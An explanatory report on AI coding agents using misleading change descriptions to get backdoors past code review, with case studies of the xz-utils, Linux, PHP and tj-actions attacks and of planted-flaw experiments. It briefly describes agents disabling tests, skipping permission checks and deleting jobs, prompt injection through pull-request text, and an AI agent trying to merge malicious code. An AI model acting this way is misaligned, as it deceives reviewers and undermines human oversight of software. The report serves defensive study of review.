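# Misleading descriptions of code changes by AI agents as cover for malicious code

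## How code changes are described, reviewed and accepted

AI coding agents edit code, run commands and submit changes to software projects with little step-by-step direction. They also write the descriptions of those changes. Many projects accept a change only after someone other than its author has reviewed it, and the reviewer usually reads the author's description before the code. If an outsider has tampered with the agent, or if the agent pursues goals its developers did not intend, a harmless-sounding description could help it get a backdoor (code planted to give someone hidden access or control) through review.

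Human attackers were the first to use misleading descriptions as cover for malicious code. The best-known example is the backdoor in the compression library xz-utils, which came to light in 2024. Like agents, human programmers write both their code and the description of it, but agents do so in far greater volume, and other agents now review a growing share of the changes.

### From edit to release

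Suppose a small open-source library counts the days between two dates, but its answer is one day short whenever the range includes 29 February. A user reports the bug, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent replaces two lines in one file and adds a six-line test that uses a leap-year date. It saves the edit as a commit, which records one set of changes with a short message, in this case "Count 29 February in date ranges". The diff, shown below the message, lists line by line what the change adds and removes.

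The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the commit to the project's main code. A pull request has a title and a free-text box, where the agent writes that the function skipped leap days, that it now counts them and that all tests pass. Such text, whether in the commit or the pull request, is the change description.

Next, a continuous integration service builds the software and runs the project's automated tests on the new version. It runs the code without using the description, which makes it a useful check on a misleading one. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and here the agent wrote the new test. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a 2026 guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, warns that some agents get a failing change through by removing tests or skipping steps. It tells reviewers to block any change that weakens the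 tests. It also warns of code that passes every test but is still wrong, which is harder to catch than an error that makes the tests fail.

A reviewer who opens the pull request sees the description first, with the diff a click away, and so has an idea of what the change ought to do before seeing any of it. This hardly matters with eight changed lines, which take a minute to read, but with several hundred the reviewer has to choose where to look. GitHub's guide offers a ten-minute routine for agents' pull requests, in which the reviewer judges the size of the job from the list of files, checks any change to the tests and build set-up, searches for duplicated helper functions, then traces the most important piece of logic from input to output. Much of a large diff then gets a quick scan at best. A description that presents one part of the change as the most important can influence which piece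 of logic the reviewer traces.

A maintainer, someone with authority over what goes into the project, decides whether to accept a change and merge it into the main code. In a small library, the maintainer is often also the reviewer. In a larger one, the maintainer may merge a change based on its title, passing tests and a colleague's approval.

Some weeks later the maintainer builds a release package, the versioned bundle that other people's tools download and install. Its changelog, or list of changes, has a line about day counts in leap years. Users who upgrade may read that line, but very few open the diff. Nothing in this step guarantees that the package contains exactly the code the reviewer saw.

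### The texts an agent may write

According to written guidance on pull requests, descriptions are meant to save the reviewer work. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) drew from such guidance eight elements that a description should contain, including the purpose of the change and an explanation of the code. They analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects and surveyed 64 developers, who valued purpose and explanation most. Of the eight elements, a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted best predicted acceptance.

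These are correlations, and the pull requests came from an archive that ends in 2019, before coding agents existed. They also don't support the idea that longer descriptions help win approval. Earlier research that Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite found no significant link between a description's length and the decision to merge. Another study they cite found that 34% of pull requests had no description. Reviewers have long dealt with missing descriptions, but an agent can write a fluent one every time with almost no effort.

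The description is also only one of several texts in which an agent can give its account of a change.

| Text | Where it appears | Who relies on it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message | Beside each commit in the project's history | Reviewers, and developers who later search for the origin of a fault | The diff of that commit |
| Pull request description | Top of the pull request page | Reviewers, maintainers, AI review tools | The whole diff |
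| Code comment | Inside the code | Anyone who reads the code, human or AI | The lines around it |
| Changelog | With the release | Users who are deciding whether to upgrade | The difference between two releases |
| Test report | In the description or the agent's session | A reviewer who does not rerun the tests | An independent test run |
| Closing report | End of the agent's session | The developer who set the task | The diff and the log of the agent's commands |

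Code comments need particular care. They don't affect how the code runs, but they are part of the diff, so a reviewer who skips the description and goes straight to the code still reads the author's account of it. The agent's closing report reaches the developer before anyone else has seen the change, and a busy developer may read it instead of the diff.

### How much of the work agents do

GitHub's own review tool, Copilot code review, has processed more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year. More than one in five code reviews on the site now involve an agent, according to GitHub. Agents also write code changes. In August 2026, the tracker Amplifying (2026) found a visible sign of an agent on 21% of the 600 most recent public pull requests. In a larger sample of 1,990, the share was 17.8%. Both counts exclude private code and miss agents whose work carries no mark.

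The share is far higher inside AI companies. Anthropic reported in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, that its Claude models write a large majority of the code that goes into its production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also lists the review of pull requests among its "blocking interventions", the controls that can stop a harmful action by one of its models before it takes effect. The in-house Anthropic Institute had earlier reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of production code, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Decoder. Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity.

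Such percentages depend heavily on what is counted. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code at the company, then added that this was true for many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the average across the company was closer to 50% at the time.

The growing volume of code changes has changed how review works. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that daily changes merged into Anthropic's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, keeps its code in a separate repository, and Claude writes about 90% of it. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews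 the diff without seeing the first agent's working history. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others check each finding. A security review runs separately, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although some parts of the code always require a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does.

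The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, and that human can be the author. When the author is a developer who assigned the work to an agent, the only person involved may know the change mainly from the agent's own report. Wang reports that from June to September the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. These figures are good evidence about ordinary bugs but weak evidence about hidden code, because a team undoes a change only after somebody notices a fault in it.

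The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objected instead that every AI reviewer in this process belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the code. Paddo's logs include 51 reviews in which a second model checked a change that Claude had already passed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. The bugs were presumably accidental, and one developer's logs cannot establish a general rate, but they suggest that a reviewer from the same family can miss what another model catches.

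Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports the November 2026 beta of a set of Anthropic agents that review pull requests on GitHub, where the review queue now limits output. According to Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, an agent on the Claude Code team also commonly handles failed tests, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other changes. Agents can therefore write a change, describe it, review it and respond to the review.

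Human review of agents' work is patchy elsewhere too. Amplifying found that 45.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests in significant public repositories had a human reviewer. Products differed widely, and Codex and Devin merged most of their own work. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests by people and agents. It reports that 62% of approvals had no comment and that one in three pull requests in team repositories was merged without any approval. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the changes they approve, so it has a commercial interest in showing that review is poor. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

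### Why a description can be false

The most common cause of a false description is probably a mistake. The agent in the leap-year example might try one fix, describe it, then switch to another and leave the old description in place. It might run a third of the tests and report that all of them pass. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents' descriptions don't match their diffs, and most such cases can be explained without bad intent.

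A second possibility is a compromised agent, one whose behaviour an outsider has altered through its training data, its tools or the material it reads. GitHub's guide describes one route. Some projects run automated workflows that copy the text of a pull request or commit message into a model's prompt, then act on the model's answer with the project's permissions. A stranger who can write that text may be able to steer the model. A change description can therefore be used to take control of an agent as well as to mislead a human reader.

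The agent may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces Anthropic's current definition, under which a computation in a model is misaligned if it influences, or plausibly could influence, the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Honest mistakes do not count. Anthropic separates misalignment that emerges naturally from misalignment that someone engineers, for instance by poisoning training data. By this definition, an agent that an outsider has poisoned is both misaligned and compromised. Separate terms are still useful because an investigator would look for an intruder if an agent was compromised, and would examine the developer's own training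 if it was misaligned.

An AI agent can be misaligned without anything like malice. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later named two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent with the same traits could disable a failing test to get its task accepted and describe the edit as cleanup.

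If the leap-year diff also contained a line that switched off a check on incoming data, and the description left it out, a reviewer could not tell whether the agent was careless, hijacked or misaligned. All three kinds of agent could produce exactly the same code and description, and the reviewer can't see the process that led to them. Asking for an explanation doesn't resolve this, because the explanation would come from the same agent and could also be misleading.

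Even a model's developer may be unable to determine afterwards whether an agent caused harm deliberately or by mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary, describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made an error, but cannot confirm this because its monitoring did not cover the session and no record exists.

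Once someone has found the problem, the right response depends on its cause. A mistake calls for a correction, a compromise for a search for the intruder, and misalignment for a second look at everything else the same model has written. But a maintainer reviewing a change has to decide without knowing the cause, and sometimes without knowing that anything is wrong. Maintainers therefore need to know which checks still work when they can't trust the author's account of a change.

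## The xz-utils backdoor and other attacks hidden behind ordinary-looking changes

Human attackers have already tested such checks. In four well-documented cases between 2003 and 2025, an attacker changed the code of a widely used project and gave a false, empty or incomplete description of the change. All four were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install and trust. The xz-utils attack left the most detailed record because the attacker posted patches, emails and commit messages publicly for more than two years.

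### How a stranger became a maintainer of xz

xz-utils is a set of file compression tools with a library called liblzma at its core. Lasse Collin designed the file format with others' help between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still looking after the software as an unpaid hobby. OpenSSH, the program through which administrators log in to remote servers, does not use liblzma itself. But Debian and several other Linux distributions, which package software for their users, modify OpenSSH in a way that loads the library indirectly. Whoever controlled this small library could therefore tamper with the login program on a great many servers.

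*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch, which added a settings file for text editors, to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. More small patches followed, all apparently sound, and Collin began merging them in early 2022. In April, someone writing as Jigar Kumar complained that patches "spend years on this mailing list", although Collin had by then accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May and June, Kumar and another newcomer, Dennis Ens, pressed Collin to find a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and asked again. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses used in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, so they were probably fake.

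By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes directly and received the project's bug reports alongside Collin. In March 2023 Jia Tan redirected the reports from Google's automated bug-finding service. According to the timeline, Jia Tan built release 5.4.2 that month, but Collin has since written on the site of Tukaani, the project behind xz, that he built and signed that package himself. Jia Tan built the packages from 5.4.3 onwards.

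In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified the lines that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions and reviewed other people's patches competently. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits, all from 2024. They suspect that automatic tools produced much of the translation, and they warn that language models could now generate believable contributions with less effort.

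Most of Jia Tan's work was legitimate. After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one and approved nearly all of them, often writing only "OK". A reviewer who had compared Jia Tan's messages with the code in 2022 or 2023 would have found little to worry about.

### What the commit messages left out

The malicious commits began in January 2024, and their stated purposes were as ordinary as those of the honest commits. Early on, Collin, the maintainer, mentioned a compression setting called the dictionary size. He now writes that his remark gave Jia Tan "a good excuse" to update something in the backdoor code. That cover story was true but incomplete.

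On 23 February Jia Tan added a batch of compressed files to the test input directory. Two of them contained most of the backdoor in scrambled form. Compression projects routinely keep compressed test files, including deliberately damaged ones, and a diff cannot show their contents in readable form. According to a README that predates Jia Tan's involvement, many of the test files were made by hand and had no better source code, so anyone who wondered where the new files came from already had an explanation.

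In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files. But according to Collin's review, the project's test script tries to decompress whatever files are in the directory. By Collin's account, calling the two "test files" was accurate but left out their main purpose.

The clearest falsehood came two weeks later, in the commit message for a change that repaired the backdoor. After version 5.6.0 came out, developers at Red Hat began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects faulty use of memory. The backdoor was causing these errors. On 5 March Jia Tan committed two fixes for a real bug in nearby code, and on 8 March a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which the timeline calls a misdirection. On 9 March Jia Tan replaced the two test files with new ones that contained the repaired backdoor. The commit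 message falsely explained that the original files had been generated from random data on Jia Tan's own machine and that using a constant seed would make them easier to reproduce.

Anyone could have checked that explanation by asking Jia Tan for the program and seed and trying to generate the files again. In *A few relevant quotes*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, rra (2024) proposed this kind of questioning. Rra also listed commit messages that did not match what the commits did as a warning sign, but admitted to probably being unable to catch them at the time. Another commenter, pizza, replied that honest developers also commit mysterious test files, and that overworked maintainers cannot solve the problem by doing more work.

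Collin's review partly supports pizza's view. Several of Jia Tan's harmless commits also had inaccurate messages. One made a bug sound more serious than it was, one named the wrong component, and one genuine fix cited a bug number with a digit missing. One of the commits that Collin labels as part of the backdoor is titled as a fix for typos in two source files. A reviewer who flagged every mismatch between message and code would have flagged honest mistakes as well as the attack.

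Hindsight also produces false alarms. After the disclosure, people became suspicious of the time zones on some commits and of a shortened security policy. Collin offers mundane explanations for the time zones, and he had asked Jia Tan to simplify related templates.

Jia Tan also sabotaged a safety feature in late February. Landlock lets Linux restrict what a running program can do, and the build process checks whether it is available. One stray character made that check fail every time in one of the project's two build systems. Collin's review corrects the timeline, which places the fault in the wrong file. He labels this change separately from the eight backdoor commits, and its purpose remains unclear. The stray character was in a readable text file for about a month without anyone raising an alarm. Velvindron (2024) reported the sabotage on 31 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma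 leading to ssh server compromise*, once people had a reason to reread everything Jia Tan had touched.

### A package that did not match its source

The code that switched the backdoor on was in the release packages but never in the public repository. Collin writes in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan created and signed the packages for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. They included an altered copy of a standard build script. When a distribution built xz from the package under the right conditions, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to liblzma.

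An extra script in a package is not suspicious in itself, because the usual packaging tools add several. The repository also had an entry telling Git to ignore this script, and Collin still considers that entry correct. The signature did not help reveal the problem either, since it proved only that Jia Tan had made the package.

The altered script was not in any commit, so no commit message described it. Someone who read every diff in the repository and fully understood the test files would have found the hidden code but not the script that triggered it. They would have had to compare the package with the source to find the script, and rra noted that nobody had written a tool to do that.

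Collin had made such a comparison by hand for an earlier release, version 5.4.5. Before it became official, he noticed that the files in Jia Tan's package had the wrong ownership and permission data. Jia Tan had probably run the wrong packaging command but would not admit it, although that would have been the easiest way to end Collin's questions. Collin built his own copy, compared the two, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. His later review confirmed that 5.4.5 was clean.

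The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have revealed the altered script, and reproducible builds are meant to make such comparisons routine. But Collin had compared the packages that time because something looked odd. He was also under time pressure. On the day of the 5.6.1 release, he had doubts about one of Jia Tan's translation changes but let it through to avoid delaying the release.

### Half a second at login

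Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating slow logins, not while reviewing xz. Over several weeks of using a development version of Debian, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time, and he had also seen Valgrind errors. He timed a rejected login at about 0.8 seconds with the new liblzma, up from 0.3 seconds before. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the delay to the xz project. He alerted Debian and a private list of distributors on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

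By then 33 days had passed since the release of 5.6.0, and 29 months since Jia Tan's first patch. The malicious versions had reached mainly test and development editions of Linux distributions. As far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody used the backdoor.

Others had seen symptoms before Freund did. A Fedora developer posting as rwmj on Hacker News (2024) recalled that the attacker had spent weeks urging Fedora to adopt the new version for its "great new features". Fedora's developers had helped the attacker to fix the Valgrind errors. Those errors were also among Freund's clues, but he investigated on his own, while Fedora's developers were working with the person who had caused them.

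Luck also helped expose the backdoor. OpenSSH was linked to liblzma through systemd, whose developers merged a change on 5 March that would have removed the link. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker learned of this change in advance and rushed. With more time, Jia Tan might have released a faster backdoor that Freund would never have noticed.

### Linux, 2003: an empty message

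Two decades earlier, an intruder tried to put a backdoor into the Linux kernel with almost no accompanying text. The kernel's developers kept their main source code in a version control system called BitKeeper. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that some people disliked BitKeeper, so there was also a copy in another system, CVS. On 4 November 2003, somebody using the user name of David Miller, a trusted kernel developer, added two lines to a core file in the CVS copy and left the log message empty. Within 22 minutes, two more entries appeared under Miller's name. One deleted 58 lines, and the other restored them with an apology for changing the wrong file.

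Larry McVoy's company, BitMover, converted the main repository into the CVS copy and checked the files after each transfer. In *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) told the kernel mailing list on 5 November that this check had flagged the file, about a day after the intrusion. Genuine entries in the copy pointed to the corresponding change in the main repository, but these three did not. Miller denied making them.

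McVoy restored the file without realising that he had found a backdoor, and assured readers that it was "not a big deal". Another developer, Matthew Dharm, asked out of curiosity which lines had changed. McVoy posted them, and in less than half an hour readers had recognised that what looked like a routine error check would let a local program take full control of the machine. McVoy admitted that he had missed it.

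Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said the change could not have reached an official release, because the people who merged code did not work from the copy. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, agreed but thought a distribution might have used the copy. Ts'o was more concerned about a patch presented as a bug fix that opens a security hole, perhaps buried among other plausible changes from a seemingly trusted sender. Comparing two repositories would not catch such a patch, because once a maintainer accepted it, both would contain the same code.

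### PHP, 2021: typo fixes under borrowed names

On 28 March 2021, a commit titled "Fix typo" appeared in the source repository of PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reproduces its full text. The commit carried the name and sign-off of Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's founder, and a marker to skip automated tests. The diff added eleven lines that would have let an outsider run code on any web server using that version of PHP.

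Nikita Popov, one of the main maintainers, spotted the change and removed it. The attacker put it back the same day, this time under Popov's name, and a colleague, Levi Morrison, removed it again. No release contained the backdoor. It survived for 5 hours and 18 minutes the first time and 1 hour and 40 minutes the second, according to the server logs and removal times listed in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021).

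This is the only one of the four attacks that people first caught by looking at new commits, and the attacker had made it easy to catch. The change was described as a typo fix but contained eleven lines of working code, which included a note about a sale to a company that deals in security flaws.

The false names caused more confusion than the false title. Nikita Popov first withdrew Lerdorf's access. When the second commit appeared, he looked for the account behind it and found no trace in the usual logs. Popov (2021) then announced that everything pointed to a break-in on the server itself. On 6 April he corrected this on PHP's developer mailing list. The server had also accepted changes by a second route, which he had not known about, and its logs recorded password logins to Lerdorf's account and his own. He added that withdrawing Lerdorf's access had made little sense even at the time,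 since anyone who could write to the repository could have put Lerdorf's name on a commit.

### tj-actions, 2025: maintenance by a bot

By 2025 bots did much routine software maintenance, and an attacker could use a bot's name instead of a person's. Projects on GitHub can add ready-made steps, called actions, to their automated workflows. One of them, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a pull request changes, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) dates the malicious commit to 16:57 UTC on 14 March 2025. The commit was titled "lock file maintenance", which means updating the record of exactly which outside packages a project uses. It listed as its author Renovate, a bot that does this chore for many projects.

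The attacker then redirected all 361 version labels of the action to the new commit, so even projects using an old version received the malicious code. The code collected passwords and access keys from the memory of the machine running the workflow and printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

A monitoring tool caught the attack while the code was running. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reports that the tool, made by Sharma's company StepSecurity, detected a connection to an unexpected network address. By 23:00 UTC, StepSecurity was warning that most versions were compromised, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised* (2025). That was about six hours after the time on the commit. Less than an hour after StepSecurity's warning, Semgrep's *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised*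 (2025) extended it to all versions.

The campaign began about three days before it became public. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) traced it to 11 March, when the attacker prepared to compromise reviewdog, another group of actions, on which tj-actions indirectly depended. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also describes reviewdog as the possible way in. According to Unit 42, the attacker first targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, using a commit under a different bot's name.

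Investigators disagree about whether the false description fooled anyone. According to Unit 42, the attacker slipped the commit into a genuine pull request from Renovate, which the project then merged automatically. Renovate's maintainer disputes this in a Hacker News comment written partly from memory. The maintainer says the attacker copied the appearance of Renovate's latest commit but never attached the result to any branch, so there was no pull request for a reviewer to approve. In this account, the disguise only made the commit less conspicuous to anyone who came across it. GitHub labeled the commit "Unverified" because it lacked the real bot's signature, but the maintainer concedes that most people ignore that label.

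If the maintainer is right, the more effective misdirection came afterwards, when the genuine Renovate bot proposed the compromised version to other projects as a routine update. Some of those projects merged such updates automatically. The proposals led to malicious code even though they were correctly attributed to the bot.

*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* describes how Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog later ran the company's AI review tool on a commit from the same campaign. The tool classified the commit as malicious and listed a misleading commit message among the warning signs. But the main reason it gave was the code for stealing secrets, and the engineers already knew the commit was malicious when they chose it.

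### What each attacker wrote and what gave it away

| Case | What the attacker wrote | What the change did | What exposed it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz-utils, 2024 | New test files, later "recreated" from a constant seed; nothing about the altered build script | Opened servers to remote control | Slow logins and memory errors | 33 days from release 5.6.0 |
| Linux, 2003 | An empty message under a trusted developer's name | Gave local programs full control of the machine | A check on the copy of the main repository | About a day |
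| PHP, 2021 | "Fix typo", under the founder's name | Let outsiders run code on web servers | Maintainers who looked at new commits | About 5 hours, then under 2 hours |
| tj-actions, 2025 | "Lock file maintenance", under a bot's name | Leaked passwords and access keys | Monitoring of network traffic | About 6 hours from the commit's timestamp |

In three of the four cases, the first alarm came from something the attacker's text could not influence, such as the speed of a login or the address of a network connection. People still had to read code to learn what had happened. The Linux check, for example, showed only that a file was wrong, and people had to read the two lines to see why.

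### The attacks nobody has found

The short times in the table are less reassuring than they look because they come only from attacks that somebody discovered. The table leaves out backdoors that are still in place. If some attacks last for years, the average over known cases will be too low by an unknown amount.

The list of what exposed the attacks has the same bias. Jia Tan's backdoor was slow, the PHP attacker barely tried to hide, and the tj-actions attacker printed stolen secrets in public logs. A more careful attacker would make fewer such mistakes and be less likely to appear in a table like this. That makes it risky to conclude that performance problems or network traffic usually give a backdoor away.

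Even when someone discovers a malicious change, it may not be recorded as an attack. McVoy had already repaired the kernel file and was ready to move on when Dharm asked to see the lines. If Dharm hadn't asked, the incident might have been recorded as unexplained tampering with a secondary copy. Maintainers presumably also reject suspicious patches without learning what the author intended.

Searching for other malicious code after an attack helps, but it can miss things. Przymus and Durieux describe new tools for scanning Linux distributions for similar backdoors. PHP's maintainers reviewed their repositories after the 2021 commits, but PHP.Watch warned that nobody could guarantee the code was completely clean. A search modelled on a known attack is also likely to miss one that works differently.

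As far as anyone knows, people carried out all four of these attacks. In July 2026, however, an AI agent tried to get malicious code merged. Known cases show that a misleading description can accompany a real attack, but not how often reviewers are fooled, because nobody knows how many attempts there have been. To measure that rate, researchers have to plant flaws themselves and count how many of them reviewers find.

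## Contests and field tests with deliberately planted flaws

In 2005 Scott Craver, a computer security researcher at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants compete for prizes by writing harmful code that looks innocent. In August 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to Linux maintainers, who did not know they were part of an experiment. Linux developers stopped accepting the university's patches as a result. Neither the contest nor the experiment produced a usable figure for how often reviewers miss a planted flaw.

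### Harmful code that looks innocent

Craver took the idea from a 2004 contest in which Daniel Horn questioned the security of electronic voting machines, according to Binghamton University. The Underhanded C Contest ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each time, Craver set a simple data-processing task in C and a misdeed to hide in the code, such as miscounting votes or skimming money from financial transactions.

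For the 2015 contest he worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. In the task, two imaginary countries had agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Inspectors had to confirm that each warhead contained real fissile material, such as plutonium, but neither country would let them see a full scan, because it would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Entrants wrote the software that compares the scan with a reference pattern and outputs only yes or no. It had to reject fakes reliably in ordinary use, yet accept one under special conditions that the host country could arrange.

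The rules of the Underhanded C Contest (2015) awarded more points for short, readable code because flaws are harder to hide in it. A standard method of comparison scored better than an unusual one, which might look suspicious. A flaw also earned more points if its author could plausibly pass it off as an innocent error once someone found it. Entrants explained their flaws in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing how the flaw worked.

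Deniability protects an attacker even after the flaw is found. A maintainer who finds what looks like an honest mistake will probably fix it and keep accepting the author's work. Unlike the PHP backdoor, the stray character in xz-utils could pass for such a mistake.

Craver's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) counted more than 40 entries. The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* (2016) reported that Linus Åkesson of Sweden won the $1,000 prize with a detector that let the host country pass off a fake warhead as real.

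About a third of the other entries used the same trick, and few of those reached the shortlist, because the judges found them too brazen, too contrived or dependent on unrealistic conditions. The judges also became suspicious of code that was more complicated than its task required. Although the entrants had three months and could choose any method, many wrote code that an alert reader would question.

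A related event, the Underhanded Crypto Contest, came closer to ordinary code review because some of its entries were patches to existing software. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2015, three of its five entries were patches to the encryption program GnuPG. Joseph Birr-Pixton won the GnuPG category with a patch that supposedly protected a secret value but actually exposed the user's private key.

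These contests show that skilled programmers can make harmful code look harmless, and that they need only a few lines to do it. They don't measure how often reviewers miss such code. The judges knew that every entry contained a flaw, while a maintainer reviewing mostly honest patches has no such warning and much less time for each one. Measuring the rate would require testing reviewers during their normal work, when they don't know which patches are bad.

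### Flawed patches sent to Linux maintainers

The Minnesota researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tried to test reviewers under those conditions. They used the term "hypocrite commits" for small patches that appear to fix a minor bug but introduce a more serious one. The description of such a patch can be accurate but incomplete, as some of Jia Tan's were.

In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) said they aimed to make the patching process in open-source software more secure. They first studied 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, to learn why reviewers struggle to catch them. They then prepared three flawed patches, each with fewer than five changed lines, and emailed them to the Linux community from an account that did not identify them. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point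 out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. By their account, maintainers in all three cases confirmed that they would not go ahead with the flawed patch.

Two later examinations contradict that account, which suggests that the maintainers were ready to accept the patches until the researchers spoke up. The first was by the programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference that had accepted the paper. According to the committee's statement (IEEE S&P, 2021), five patches came from two anonymous addresses. Three of the patches contained bugs, and Linux developers accepted none of those three.

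The other is a set of slides, *Trust and the Linux development model* (Greg KH, 2024). In them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, went through the patches one at a time.

| Patch | What the researchers meant it to be | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A valid change | Maintainers merged it, then removed it later because the sender had used a false name |
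| 2 | Flawed | Flawed | The maintainer rejected it at once as a repeat of an earlier attempted fix |
| 3 | Flawed | Flawed | The maintainer quickly saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, but got no answer |
| 4 | Flawed | Flawed | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, and the sender apologised |
| 5 | A genuine fix, sent from the wrong account by accident | Unrelated to the study | Maintainers ignored it because the author's name, "James Bond", was invalid |

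Greg KH concluded that the maintainers had caught every bad patch and that the kernel's process had worked, but he added, "We got lucky". The programme committee was more cautious, noting that developers had rejected the three patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs. Patch 2 is a clear example, since a maintainer who rejects a patch as a duplicate may never check it for flaws. Patch 1 was a different kind of failure, because the researchers had misunderstood the code. According to Greg KH, their paper still counted it as a bad patch.

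That leaves two patches in which a maintainer recognised an error, though possibly not the one that mattered. Even if maintainers had caught the error that mattered in all three patches, this would have proved little, because a reviewer who misses half of all such patches would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Derek Jones, who writes about research on software engineering, also considered three submissions too few for any meaningful statistical analysis. He complained in The Shape of Code's *software engineering experiments sell the idea not the results* (2021) that the paper left out the outcome of its experiment. The committee called the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in some cases misleading, and found no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims.

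### The dispute over consent

Most of the anger concerned the use of maintainers as unwitting test subjects. Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, and several people objected. On 1 December Sarah Jamie Lewis and others protested to the conference chairs in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study appeared to have experimented on open-source developers. One of the four researchers who first raised the matter, signing as rmayr, explained the objection further in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). rmayr argued that wasting people's time without their consent harms them, and that deliberate deception makes the offence worse. If asking for consent would ruin an experiment of great public value, rmayr wrote, an independent committee has to supervise it closely.

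No such committee had supervised this experiment. Wu and Lu did not consult their university's ethics board beforehand because they believed they were studying a process, not individuals. They applied afterwards, and the board ruled that the study was not research on human subjects. The programme committee then decided to keep the paper. It later admitted that it should not have accepted a ruling obtained after the experiment, and found that the board had received too little detail about what the researchers had done.

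The researchers apologised for wasting maintainers' time but argued that they had kept the patches short and that no flawed code had entered any version of Linux. They had not asked maintainers for permission because, according to *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021), the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches".

This problem also limits the contests, but a test can be hidden from reviewers without being hidden from everyone. One commenter on LWN compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that someone senior authorises those tests and that employees have usually accepted the terms. Wu and Lu (2021) later came to a similar view. When they withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021, they wrote that they should have asked the community's leaders to approve the goals and methods beforehand.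 They also did not want other researchers to copy their approach. The conference chairs had been preparing a vote on whether to retract the paper.

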